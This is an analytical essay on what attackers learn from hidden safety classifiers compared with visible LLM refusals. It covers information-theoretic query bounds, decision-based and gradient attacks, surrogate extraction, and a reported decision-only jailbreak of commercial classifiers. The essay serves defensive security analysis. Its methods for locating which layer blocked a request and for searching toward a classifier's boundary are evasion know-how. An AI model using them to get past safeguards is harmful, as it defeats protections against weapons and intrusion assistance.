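# What attackers learn from hidden safety classifiers and from visible model refusals

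## What a refusal and a block each tell the user

Developers who run large language models online have two main ways of stopping requests that would help someone do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. In a model refusal, the model generating the text declines in natural language. In a classifier block, a separate model checks whether the exchange is harmful and, if so, stops the request or the reply. The user may then learn little more than that it was blocked.

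The difference matters because an attacker whose request fails will usually reword it and try again, guided only by the service's earlier responses. The feedback signal is everything the attacker can observe after one query (text, error codes, scores and response time). One argument for classifiers is that their feedback signal helps an attacker less than a refusal does.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on how the Forum's member companies try to keep their most capable models from causing severe harm, treats refusals and classifiers as separate kinds of safeguard. Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of declining, then rewarding the replies that human or AI raters prefer. According to the Forum, this changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, so a model that declines a direct request may still comply with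 a reworded one. To build a classifier, a developer can prompt an ordinary language model to label text as harmful or not, train a model for that one job, or fit a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works from the generating model's internal activations. Many classifiers produce a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the service intervenes.

### One request through a guarded service

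*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual components of an AI system's defenses: a filter on incoming requests, a model trained to decline harmful ones, and a filter on replies. A request for instructions for making a chemical weapon would face these defenses.

The input classifier checks a request before the generating model receives it. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for protecting small language models, has a simple version. It lets through requests that match a list of benign patterns. It rejects any other request that triggers either the pattern rules or a detector of manipulative prompts, without passing it to the generating model, and records which policy was triggered. That record is a flag, meaning the provider's note that a classifier labeled a query or reply harmful, and it exists whether or not anyone tells the user. The user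 sees a fixed notice or an error code.

If the input classifier lets the request through, the generating model may decline it, and the user gets a written reply.

If the model starts to comply instead, the output classifier is the last chance to stop it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that works while the reply is streaming. At each token it estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the stream once the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps the text that has already arrived. During the team's testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a serious break of the system until the team traced it to that error.

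| Where the request stops | What comes back | What an attacker can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | A fixed notice or error code, no text from the model | The classifier objected. Nothing about the model. |
| Generating model | A reply in natural language | The input classifier passed the request and the model objected, often with grounds. |
| Output classifier | A notice, sometimes after part of an answer | The input classifier passed the request and the model had begun to answer. |

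The last row suggests that blocks can give information away. An output block is evidence that the attacker has already passed two of the three obstacles, which is more encouraging than most refusals. But attackers can only infer this if they can tell which layer stopped them. McKenzie and colleagues designed an attack that defeats the layers one at a time, and it relied heavily on knowing which layer had stopped each failed attempt. They advise providers to give every rejection the same format and response time, since a block that arrives before the model could have written anything reveals which layer it came from.

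Some services no longer fit the three-stage picture exactly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the request and the reply together. If the stronger classifier clears the exchange, the user gets an ordinary answer and no sign that the probe flagged it.

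### What a worded refusal can carry

Researchers define "refusal" quite broadly. *Safe responses matter* (2026), a paper on models that decline too much, counts any reply that explicitly or implicitly fails to follow the core instruction, including moral lectures and citations of policy. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which examines refusals to people doing legitimate cybersecurity work, sorts typical refusal phrases into statements of inability, policy references, ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings. A misuse warning shows an attacker which harm the model connected with the request, while a flat statement of inability reveals almost nothing.

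Between them, refusals can contain:

- The reason for declining. If the reply mentions weapons, the attacker knows that the disguise around the request failed and what showed through it.
- The part objected to. A model that answers four questions out of five has marked the boundary fairly precisely.
- The policy applied, which suggests what kind of request would fall outside it.
- A partial or softened answer. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, says that some categories of instruction call for "refusal or safe completion", so a reply can decline the dangerous detail and still help with the rest. The attacker then has a starting point and can ask for a bit more.
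- Wording that varies between attempts. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same request can draw a curt reply once and a discursive one the next time. Across many attempts the differences let an attacker rank versions of a request by how close each seemed to come.

The ranking is less reliable than it sounds because part of the variation is random. Even deciding whether a reply is a refusal takes some judgement. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, three of the paper's authors labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their automatic detector, which looked for set phrases, matched the majority label 80% of the time and found more refusals than the people did. An attack program that detects refusals with a phrase list would make similar mistakes, though one that uses a second language model would probably make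 fewer.

### What a bare block leaves out

The simplest kind of block gives an attacker one bit of information, whether the request was blocked. If the request was ten paragraphs long, the attacker doesn't learn which paragraph caused the block.

A block also doesn't show the attacker what the generating model would have done. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran disguised harmful requests, 100 per test, through a text classifier in front of two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The classifier blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred requests, and the models refused another 34 to 44. An attacker who got past the classifier would therefore still have been refused about half the time or more, and could not have predicted this from the blocks.

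Zhang and colleagues drew the harmful request as a picture and compared a classifier that can read images with one that reads only text. Users would have seen nearly the same thing from both services, which refused 100 and 91 of every hundred requests. The image-reading classifier produced 99 of its service's 100 refusals. The text-only classifier produced none of the 91, because the harness never passed it the picture, so all of those refusals came from the model behind it. The researchers could tell the two sources apart because they knew the exact sentence their classifier returned. They point out that an attacker outside the system doesn't know that sentence and has to work out which source a refusal came from.

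That sentence was worded as a refusal, which is one reason a block and a refusal can be hard to tell apart. A provider can have a classifier block return polite prose that a user would take for the model's own reply. A block can also tell the user more than that the request was stopped. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's current documentation for developers, classifier blocks are labeled "refusal" and usually come with a policy category and a one-sentence explanation. A provider can also run a classifier over exchanges in which the model refused and keep the flags, so a user who sees only mild refusals may be accumulating a record of flags.

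### Levels of access

It helps to write the classifier down as a function. Let s(x) be the harm score it gives to a request x, and let τ be the provider's threshold, so that the service blocks x whenever s(x) ≥ τ. Attackers differ in how much of this they can see. From richest to poorest:

1. Weights and gradients. With the classifier's weights on their own computer (white-box access), attackers can compute s(x) for any x, and also its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most changes the score. Text comes in whole words and doesn't bend smoothly, so the gradient doesn't hand over a finished answer, but it does indicate which changes are worth trying. All the trying happens offline, where the provider can't flag it.
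2. Scores. The attacker sees the number s(x) and nothing of how it came about. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an edit takes the score from 0.93 to 0.88. The service blocks both versions, but the attacker knows that the edit helped.
3. Text. The attacker reads the model's replies, including its refusals, and has to guess from the wording whether an edit helped.
4. The one-bit signal. The attacker sees only whether s(x) ≥ τ. Requests that score 0.93 and 0.51 look identical. An automated search that works from this alone is a decision-based attack.

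Everything below the top level is black-box access, meaning that the attacker sees only responses to queries.

The ranking of scores and text is approximate. "Scores" can mean the classifier's harm score, as above, or the probabilities that the generating model assigns to its next words, which some services also expose. Text can also reveal a lot. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that seeing a model's written reasoning reduced the number of queries an attack needed by more than seeing its word probabilities did.

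Users' access to a service can also differ by part. They commonly see the generating model's text, get about one bit of information from the classifier, and have no access to the weights of either.

### The attacker, and what counts as winning

The attacker here is a person or program that has an account and can send requests, read what comes back, edit and resend, and perhaps open more accounts. This excludes anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, since they run the whole system and can leave the classifier out.

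A universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker than a single harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain and draws out highly detailed information. They reason from the case of a non-expert who wants to carry out a long technical process. The approach has to be reliable because that person can't check the answers, it has to work on nearly all queries because the process has many steps, and it has to produce detailed information because general knowledge doesn't help with the lab work.

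Studies define a universal jailbreak differently. Sharma and colleagues ran a contest that gave participants ten forbidden questions and looked for one strategy that would get all of them answered. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a strategy as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Other things being equal, a finding of "no universal jailbreak" is therefore a stronger result under FAR.AI's definition than under an all-ten rule.

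Looking for a universal jailbreak takes many attempts, most of which fail, so the search is where feedback and flags ought to matter most.

### Three claims about hidden classifiers

The supposed advantage of a hidden classifier over a visible refusal is really a bundle of three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- The signal is poorer, so an attacker learns less from each failure.
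- There are no gradients to follow, so the attacker has to search half-blind.
- Each failed attempt leaves a flag, and enough flags can cost the attacker the account.

Whether a block tells an attacker less than a refusal depends as much on the refusals as on the blocks. A model that answers every harmful request with the same one-line apology reveals hardly more than a block does. A block may also be easier to use, because it is unambiguous and a program can act on it without interpretation, whereas a refusal contains more information but is harder to read. How many queries the wording of refusals saves an attacker is an empirical question.

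The claim about gradients is true of nearly every closed service, so it doesn't distinguish a block from a refusal. A company that keeps its classifier's weights private normally keeps the generating model's weights private too. The claim matters more for open-weight models, but even there it depends on whether the attacker can find a decent surrogate, a model the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the hidden one. It also depends on transfer, which is when an input developed against one model works against another. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers strictly separate the models they use as filters from the models they publish, which makes a good surrogate harder to find. Critics would call this protection security through obscurity, meaning that it lasts only while attackers don't know how the system works.

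Flags are different because they can work whatever the attacker knows, as long as the provider acts on them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses it may prohibit, and revoking access among the consequences, so under that policy a user could lose access just for trying to find a jailbreak. How much this deters attackers depends on how much a replacement account costs. A provider could also flag the exchanges its model refuses, which would let it take the same action against attackers without blocking anything.

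## Theory: how many queries a signal costs an attacker

Information theory can compare feedback signals by measuring, in bits, how much an attacker learns from each reply. The number of bits per reply determines the minimum number of replies the attacker needs to uncover a given secret. By this measure, hidden classifiers reveal less than visible refusals, though with the large caveat that attackers can get more bits from the same signal by choosing better queries.

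### Entropy and the yes-or-no signal

The entropy of a signal is the average uncertainty about it before it arrives. For a signal with two possible values, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p·log2(p) − (1−p)·log2(1−p)

If a classifier blocks half of an attacker's queries, each answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can have. If it blocks 99% of them, the entropy falls to 0.081 bits, and at 99.9% it falls to 0.011 bits, because the attacker already expects a block and learns little from seeing one. At a block rate of 99.9%, a query that gets through provides about 10 bits, but this happens too rarely to add much to the average. The entropy is the same when the allowed and blocked shares are swapped, so if a classifier lets 99% of queries through, each answer also reveals at most 0.081 bits on average.

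The entropy of a signal Z is only an upper bound on how much it reveals about an unknown quantity T. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. Suppose T is a fair coin flip and Z reports it correctly nine times out of ten. Z is equally likely to be heads or tails, so its entropy is 1 bit, but it carries only 0.53 bits about T because the rest of its entropy comes from random errors.

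### A floor on the number of queries

In their October 2025 paper, Kaneko and Baldwin model an attack as inference through a channel. Each query returns a feedback signal Z that depends on a hidden property T, and the attacker tries to work out T from these signals.

They give a bound for the case where T has K possible values, which the formula treats as equally likely. The attacker starts with log2 K bits of uncertainty, and N replies with I bits each remove at most N·I of them. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how much uncertainty can remain if the attacker's final guess is wrong with probability at most ε. At most 1 bit remains about whether the guess is right, plus, in the fraction ε of cases where it's wrong, at most log2 K bits about the true value. So log2 K − N·I can't be more than 1 + ε·log2 K, which rearranges to

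N ≥ ((1−ε)·log2 K − 1) / I

If K = 2^40, about a trillion possibilities, and the attacker accepts a 10% chance of being wrong, the numerator is 0.9 × 40 − 1 = 35 bits.

| Share of the attacker's queries blocked | Most bits per answer | Fewest queries for 2^40 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 35 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 75 |
| 99% | 0.081 | about 430 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | about 3,070 |

A worded refusal can reveal more per query than any signal in the table. If a model's refusals fell into eight equally common kinds that the attacker could tell apart, each reply would carry up to 3 bits and the floor would drop to 12 queries. A paragraph of text has far more entropy than 3 bits, but much of it comes from the model's random choice of words and is unrelated to T.

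The right choice of K is less obvious. The bound counts the queries needed to single out one value among K, which suits an attempt to extract a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), one of the attacks that Kaneko and Baldwin tested. For jailbreaks, they define T as a flag for success or failure, so K is 2, the numerator is −ε, and the bound gives no information. To get a useful number, T has to be something like "which of K possible disguises works". Usually more than one would work, which lowers the bound. If 1,024 of 2^40 possible disguises work, the attacker has to find roughly 30 bits instead of 40.

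Nobody knows these quantities for a real classifier, so the ratios between the rows are more informative than the query counts. Compared with a 50% block rate, and all else being equal, a 99% block rate raises the minimum number of queries about twelvefold, and a 99.9% block rate raises it almost ninetyfold.

### The simpler bound, and where its proof goes wrong

Kaneko and Baldwin's headline result is a simpler formula, which they give for unknowns of every kind:

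N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from the university where both work, presents this version to a general audience. As printed, it is false for a one-bit unknown. Let T be a fair coin flip that each reply reveals without noise, so that I is 1 bit. One query then determines T with no error, but the formula requires 7 queries for an error rate of 1%, 10 for 0.1%, and infinitely many for certainty.

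The formula also fails when the signal is noisy. For a signal that is right nine times out of ten (0.53 bits), it requires 19 queries to reach an error rate of 0.1%. But an attacker who asks nine times and takes the majority answer is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, provided the errors are independent.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Let F be Fano's ceiling on the uncertainty that can remain at error rate ε, and H(T) the entropy of T. The earlier steps show that F ≥ H(T) − N·I, and that F < log2(1/ε) for a one-bit unknown if ε is below one half. Together these give N·I > H(T) − log2(1/ε), not N·I ≥ log2(1/ε) as the proof claims. Because the ε term is subtracted, the guarantee gets weaker as the attacker demands more accuracy. For a fair coin flip, using Fano's ceiling exactly gives N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I, which never rises above 1/I, however small ε is.

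Several things survive:

- The bound for K possibilities is sound. When K is large enough it implies the simpler formula, but only as a much weaker statement. For 2^40 possibilities, a 10% error rate and 1 bit per answer, the simpler formula gives 4 queries and the full bound gives 35.
- The floor is inversely proportional to I in both formulas. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, in which query counts fell roughly in proportion as the estimated information rose, support this part and don't test the part about ε.
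- For noisy signals, the cost of settling a one-bit question does grow with log(1/ε), but the divisor is a different quantity. It is the expected log-likelihood ratio, meaning how strongly a typical reply favours the true answer over the false one.

The appendix to Kaneko and Baldwin's preprint in fact defines "mutual information" as this expected ratio, which can differ greatly from the usual mutual information. For the nine-in-ten signal, the ratio is about 2.5 bits and the usual mutual information is 0.53 bits. Dividing by 2.5 gives a minimum of about 4 queries on average, which is compatible with the nine-vote majority. For a noiseless signal, the ratio is infinite, so the contradiction with the coin flip disappears too.

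They also claim that even a modest leak changes how the number of queries an attack needs grows with the accuracy the attacker wants. They describe the number needed without a leak as quadratic in one place and as about 1/ε in another, but neither rate follows from their theorems.

### Why a cap on bits slows an attacker but doesn't stop one

The rows for 99% and 99.9% apply only while the classifier blocks that share of the attacker's queries. With a fixed classifier, the share depends entirely on what the attacker sends.

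In the simplest, one-dimensional case, an attacker can make a request more or less explicit in small steps, and the classifier blocks everything above a cut-off with 1,024 equally likely positions. If the attacker starts at the explicit end and steps down, nearly every answer is "blocked". The first answer carries only 0.011 bits, and the search takes about 500 queries on average. An attacker who uses binary search starts in the middle, where "blocked" and "allowed" are equally likely, so the answer carries a full bit and rules out half the positions. The attacker then tests the middle of the remaining half each time and finds the cut-off in 10 queries, about one-fiftieth as many. Each further query halves the remaining interval, so pinning down the cut-off a thousand times more finely takes only ten more queries.

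Kaneko and Baldwin try to cover attackers who adapt. They define I as the information in the single most informative query available, and claim that N replies can't reveal more than N times that. But they measure I before the attack starts, and a query that would reveal almost nothing then can reveal much more later. For example, suppose a secret consists of which of a thousand houses was chosen and the results of a thousand coin flips recorded there, and each yes-or-no question may concern only one house. At the start no question carries more than 0.011 bits. After at most 999 questions the attacker knows the house, and from then on each question about a flip yields a full bit. The attacker gets all 1,010 bits in under 2,000 queries, while the claimed limit is about 23 bits. A search for a jailbreak could plausibly go the same way, with almost every prompt blocked until one wording gets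 through and small variations on it become informative.

No attacker can get more than N·h(p) bits from N yes-or-no answers, where p is the average share of queries blocked over the whole run. So the floor of 3,070 queries is right for an attacker whose queries are blocked 99.9% of the time. But it doesn't measure how hard it is to find queries closer to the boundary, which is what a provider would want to know.

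The classifier also blocks about half of the queries in a binary search, so a strict limit on blocks can make even a one-dimensional search take many more queries. In the example with 1,024 positions, an attacker who can be blocked at most three times needs up to 19 queries to be sure of finding the cut-off. With two blocks the number is 45, and with one it's 1,023, because the only method sure to work is to start at the harmless end and move up one position at a time.

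### Which classifiers are easy to evade with yes-or-no queries

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies the same problem for spam filters. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows, and can submit any other message and see the verdict. The attacker also has an ideal message and a penalty for each change to it. The aim is to find an allowed message whose penalty is at or near the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially (as a fixed power, not exponentially) with the number of features the filter examines.

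Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can do this for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous, the attacker can estimate the weights one at a time by binary search and get as close to the minimum cost as desired. If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word is present, even finding out whether a given feature ever affects the verdict can be computationally intractable. The attacker can still get within twice the minimum cost when all changes have equal cost, without learning how every feature affects the verdict.

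Their hard case is a filter that allows exactly two messages, one that the attacker already has and another that would suit the attacker much better. Every other message comes back "blocked", so the attacker can only guess, and the number of possible messages grows exponentially with the number of features. A short logical formula is enough to define such a filter.

Lowd and Meek also ran their method against two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages, with a thousand runs for each combination of filter and word list. When the attacker could add or remove any of 23,000 English words, the median run took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other, and the worst took almost 6.5 million. Limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words cut the medians to 25,000 and 10,000. The medians exclude the 16% of runs against one filter, and 28%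 against the other, in which the search never found a first word that changed the verdict. More than half of the evasions were within 17% of the minimum cost. So even for linear classifiers, which are the easy case, "polynomially many" queries meant tens or hundreds of thousands of test messages. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, however, and say that knowledge of the domain could reduce the number of queries considerably.

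*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the theory to classifiers whose blocked or allowed region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and many anomaly detectors. Mapping the boundary of a general convex region takes exponentially many queries, but the paper shows that an attacker can often evade the classifier without making that many.

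Suppose the blocked region is convex and the attacker wants to minimize the sum of the changes to a message. To test whether a given limit on that sum is large enough, the attacker changes one feature at a time by the full limit, in each direction, which takes 2D queries for D features. If any of these messages gets through, the limit is large enough. If the classifier blocks them all, it also blocks everything between them because the region is convex, so the limit is too small. The attacker repeats this test in a binary search for the smallest limit that works.

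The result depends heavily on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is straight-line distance, the set of points within budget extends beyond those 2D test points, and covering the extra region takes exponentially many queries. For 100 features and an attacker who accepts twice the minimum cost, Nelson and colleagues' lower bound is about 1.3 million queries. If cost is instead the sum of the changes, their algorithm needs at most about 1,000 queries, provided the attacker already knows the minimum cost to within a factor of 1,000.

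| Classifier | How the attacker counts cost | Queries needed, for D features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, continuous features | Sum of changes | Roughly proportional to D |
| Convex blocked region | Sum of changes | Roughly proportional to D |
| Convex allowed region | Sum of changes | Polynomial, of order D^5 |
| Convex blocked region | Straight-line distance | Exponential in D in the worst case |
| Arbitrary logical rule | Most costs of interest | Exponential in D in the worst case |

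The third row counts as efficient in theory, but with a thousand features, D^5 is 10^15, more queries than anyone could send to an online service.

### Why the results don't carry over to language-model classifiers

The theorems assume that the attacker can submit any point in feature space, whereas attackers of a language model send text. A linear probe is a linear classifier, but its features are the generating model's internal activations, which no outside user can set directly. Nelson and colleagues list the same problem among the obstacles to using their own algorithms, because real queries have to be legitimate objects such as emails, and it is generally difficult to construct an email with a desired set of features.

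There is also no reason to expect the region that a language-model classifier blocks to be convex. It isn't clear what lies halfway between two prompts, and a deep network can draw a boundary of almost any shape. So neither the easy results nor the hard ones in the table apply to such a classifier.

The notion of cost also fits jailbreaks badly. A spammer wants a message as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch. Someone looking for a jailbreak may accept a ten-page prompt if the answer is useful, which leaves much more room to search than a spammer has. But the generating model still has to give a good answer, and no measure of distance between prompts captures whether it will. A universal jailbreak also has to work on many requests, a problem that neither paper considers.

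Both papers assume a fixed classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same input and that the attacker can query without penalty. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after the filter is retrained. Nelson and colleagues mention noisy and partly visible answers as further obstacles. They also point out that their searches all start from the message the attacker wants to send, which makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer from the queries. This doesn't affect a theorem about the best possible attack, but it matters to a provider that keeps a record of flagged queries.

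The lower bounds transfer to real systems no better than the algorithms do. They are worst-case results, so an exponential bound means that any search method will need exponentially many queries against some classifier in the family. A particular deployed classifier may be much easier to evade. The bounds also apply to an attacker who starts with two examples and a rough idea of the type of classifier, and who insists on a near-optimal evasion. Real attackers can start with a surrogate or with jailbreaks that worked on other models, and will usually accept any input that works.

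## Experiments on hidden gradients, and the charge of security through obscurity

The query counts above apply to attackers who see only a classifier's verdicts. An attacker who has the weights can skip most of that search by computing the gradient from them.

### What a gradient is worth

Suppose a classifier reduces each request to three numbers, x1, x2 and x3. It combines them as z = 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 − x3 and turns the total into a harm score s = 1/(1 + e^−z), which lies between 0 and 1. The service blocks any request that scores 0.5 or more, meaning z is at least 0. A request at (1, 1, 0) has z = 2.5 and s ≈ 0.92, so the service blocks it.

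The gradient of s at that point is (0.14, 0.035, −0.07). Each entry is the rate at which the score changes as the corresponding number increases. Lowering x1 therefore reduces the score four times as fast as lowering x2, and raising x3 also reduces it. An attacker who moves all three numbers directly against the gradient reaches the threshold after a distance of 1.1, compared with 5 if they change x2 alone.

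For an input of three numbers, trial and error would work almost as well as using the gradient. But a colour image 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers. Anyone with the weights can compute the gradient for all of them in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions.

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an early gradient method for language models that repeatedly edits a string of text attached to the request. The survey rates gradient-based methods as highly effective but computationally intensive and often unrealistic against services that restrict access.

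### Estimating the gradient through queries

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time. In the example, raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 moves the score from 0.9241 to 0.9255, a rate of about 0.14. This takes one query for each input and one for the starting point, so 4 queries here and 150,529 for the image. Rounding distorts the estimate. With only two decimals shown, the score would appear to go from 0.92 to 0.93, and the estimated rate would be seven times too high.

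If the attacker sees only the service's decisions, the method fails at (1, 1, 0), because the service blocks the request before and after every small change. The attacker first has to find a point on the boundary, for example by binary search between a blocked input and an allowed one. Small random steps from that point land on both sides of the boundary. Reversing the sign of the allowed steps and then averaging all the steps gives a rough estimate of the gradient.

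The quality of this estimate depends on the number of random steps, n, relative to the number of inputs, D. Each step contributes a consistent part along the gradient, with an average size of 0.80, and noise in all the other directions, which shrinks as n grows. If the boundary is nearly flat and D is large, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

0.80 / √(0.64 + D/n)

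where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. With n = D the cosine is 0.62, and with n = 10·D it is 0.93. So an attacker with decisions needs about ten times as many queries as one with precise scores, and still gets a slightly worse answer. In practice attackers rarely need a good answer. They can take a small step in a poorly estimated direction, estimate again, and make progress with far fewer than D queries a time.

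### Hosted models hide their gradients too

If a company hosts both a classifier and a model that refuses, attackers lack the gradients of both, so the classifier has no advantage in this respect. Some classifiers are public. Meta published the weights of Llama Guard, a language model trained to label exchanges as safe or unsafe, and Google published the weights of ShieldGemma. Anyone can compute gradients for these classifiers, just as they can for an open-weight model that generates text.

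A service can also put a published classifier in front of a hosted model. The classifier's gradients then stay hidden only until an attacker works out which classifier it is.

A model that refuses a request is also classifying it. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Targeting Alignment* that safety training embeds a classifier inside the generating model, and that an attacker with the weights can approximate it using only parts of the model. This makes refusals and hidden safety classifiers more alike than they look from outside.

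How much open weights help an attacker is less clear than the theory suggests. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, ran the same 16 black-box attacks on hosted and open-weight models. The attacks turned a harmless response into a harmful one at nearly equal rates, 20.4% for hosted models and 21.2% for open-weight ones. Open-weight models gave more harmful answers overall (36.8% against 26.5%), mostly because they more often answered the request even without an attack. Black-box attacks were therefore not noticeably more effective against open-weight models in this test, though access to the weights also lets an attacker use other methods.

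### Image defences that hid the gradient

Researchers spent several years trying to protect image classifiers by making their gradients useless. Defensive distillation, the best-known attempt, trains a second network on the outputs of a first in a way that makes the second extremely confident.

Multiplying z by 10 in the three-number classifier leaves the boundary at z = 0, so the classifier blocks the same requests. But the score at (1, 1, 0) is now so close to 1 that the first entry of the gradient falls from 0.14 to about 0.0000000003. The gradient is almost zero in every direction, so an attack program that follows it stops, although the nearest input that evades the classifier is no further away.

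*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reports that distillation at first appeared to cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When attackers computed the gradient from the values before the final step, the equivalent of z, their success rate returned to almost 100%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that the problem was widespread. A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without useful ones, and the three researchers use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence necessarily has this effect. They found three ways it happens and a way round each:

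- Some defences include a step that has no proper derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image. The attacker runs the real step when making predictions and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some add randomness, so that each gradient is different. The attacker averages over many random draws.
- Some feed the output of one calculation into the next so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the long chain.

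They then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as able to withstand attackers who had the weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely, leaving the classifiers with 0% to 9% accuracy, and defeated the seventh in part, leaving it with 55%. The other two used adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier to label attack images correctly. Their classifiers kept 47% and 15% accuracy, against different sizes of perturbation, so these defences were also far from secure.

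Hiding a classifier's weights is a stronger protection than masking its gradient, so hidden classifiers won't necessarily fail the same way. Athalye and colleagues' attackers had the weights and only had to repair a broken gradient, whereas attackers of a hosted classifier don't have the weights. The findings still apply to testing, because when gradient attacks fail, the classifier may be robust or the attack may have lacked a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues list signs of the second case, such as black-box attacks outperforming attacks that use the weights. Other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that some defences with masked gradients don't show the signs.

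### Attacks that need only the decision

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack that worked well on large image classifiers. It starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong, which can be random noise, and moves in small random steps toward the original picture, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified. The final image looks like the original to a person but is still misclassified.

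The Boundary Attack found changes about as small as the best gradient attacks did, but it needed far more predictions. On one standard network, an efficient gradient attack called DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 backward passes, and the stronger Carlini and Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack used no gradients but needed 1,200,000 predictions to run until it stopped improving, though its changes became almost invisible to people much earlier. It also worked on networks protected by defensive distillation, finding changes of fairly similar size with and without the protection, because it never uses the gradient that distillation hides.

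Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the name each returned. These models were harder to fool than those in the laboratory tests. Most of the successful images differed more from the originals, and some had slightly visible noise.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the original attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and that later work reduced this by one to three orders of magnitude. A later attack, OPT, estimates a gradient by measuring the distance to the boundary in many random directions, with a binary search for each. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump avoid most of those queries by using one yes-or-no query per direction. RayS tests changes to whole blocks of pixels instead of estimating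 a gradient.

The researchers ran these attacks against one network, stopping when half the images were within a fixed distance of the original:

| Attack | Median queries, limit on total change | Median queries, limit on change to any one value |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | not tested |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | not tested |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | not tested |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 3,591 |
| RayS | not tested | 328 |

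The Boundary Attack does much better here than the figure of 100,000 implies, because this stopping point is easier to reach. The two columns also use different measures of distance, so RayS's 328 is not evidence that it would do best in the other column. Still, an attack that only a patient research lab could run in 2017 took a few hundred or a few thousand queries by 2023, without any defender publishing weights to make this possible. A real service would have flagged about half or more of the queries in each attack, which matters if it bans users for flagged queries.

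Language-model classifiers are harder to attack than image classifiers. An image attacker can start with random noise and gradually turn it into the desired picture, but a harmless question doesn't turn into a dangerous one as smoothly. Decision-only search has now worked on language-model classifiers too. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an attack that defeated classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI using only whether each input was blocked. It took about 660,000 queries at Anthropic, costing about $330, and about 800,000 at OpenAI, costing about $210. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and the method took months to develop.

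### Copying a hidden safeguard

An attacker can build a surrogate of the hidden classifier and use the surrogate's gradient instead of estimating the original's. To do this, the attacker sends inputs to the classifier, records the outputs and trains a new model to reproduce them, a process called model extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, says that a copy can approximate the original's decision boundaries and sometimes its architecture or parameters. But *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) points out that a copy can be accurate enough to be useful and still miss the exact boundary, which matters most to an attacker trying to evade the classifier.

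The feedback an attacker receives affects how fast the copy improves. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) reports experiments in copying logistic regression models on seven datasets. If the original returned only labels, the rate of disagreement between copy and original should in theory fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many. If the original also returned the nearest input that would have received the opposite label, disagreement fell roughly exponentially. A safety classifier that told users the smallest edit that would get them through would therefore be very easy to copy. Anyone is unlikely to build one, but a refusal that offers to answer a slightly safer version of the question gives away some of the same information.

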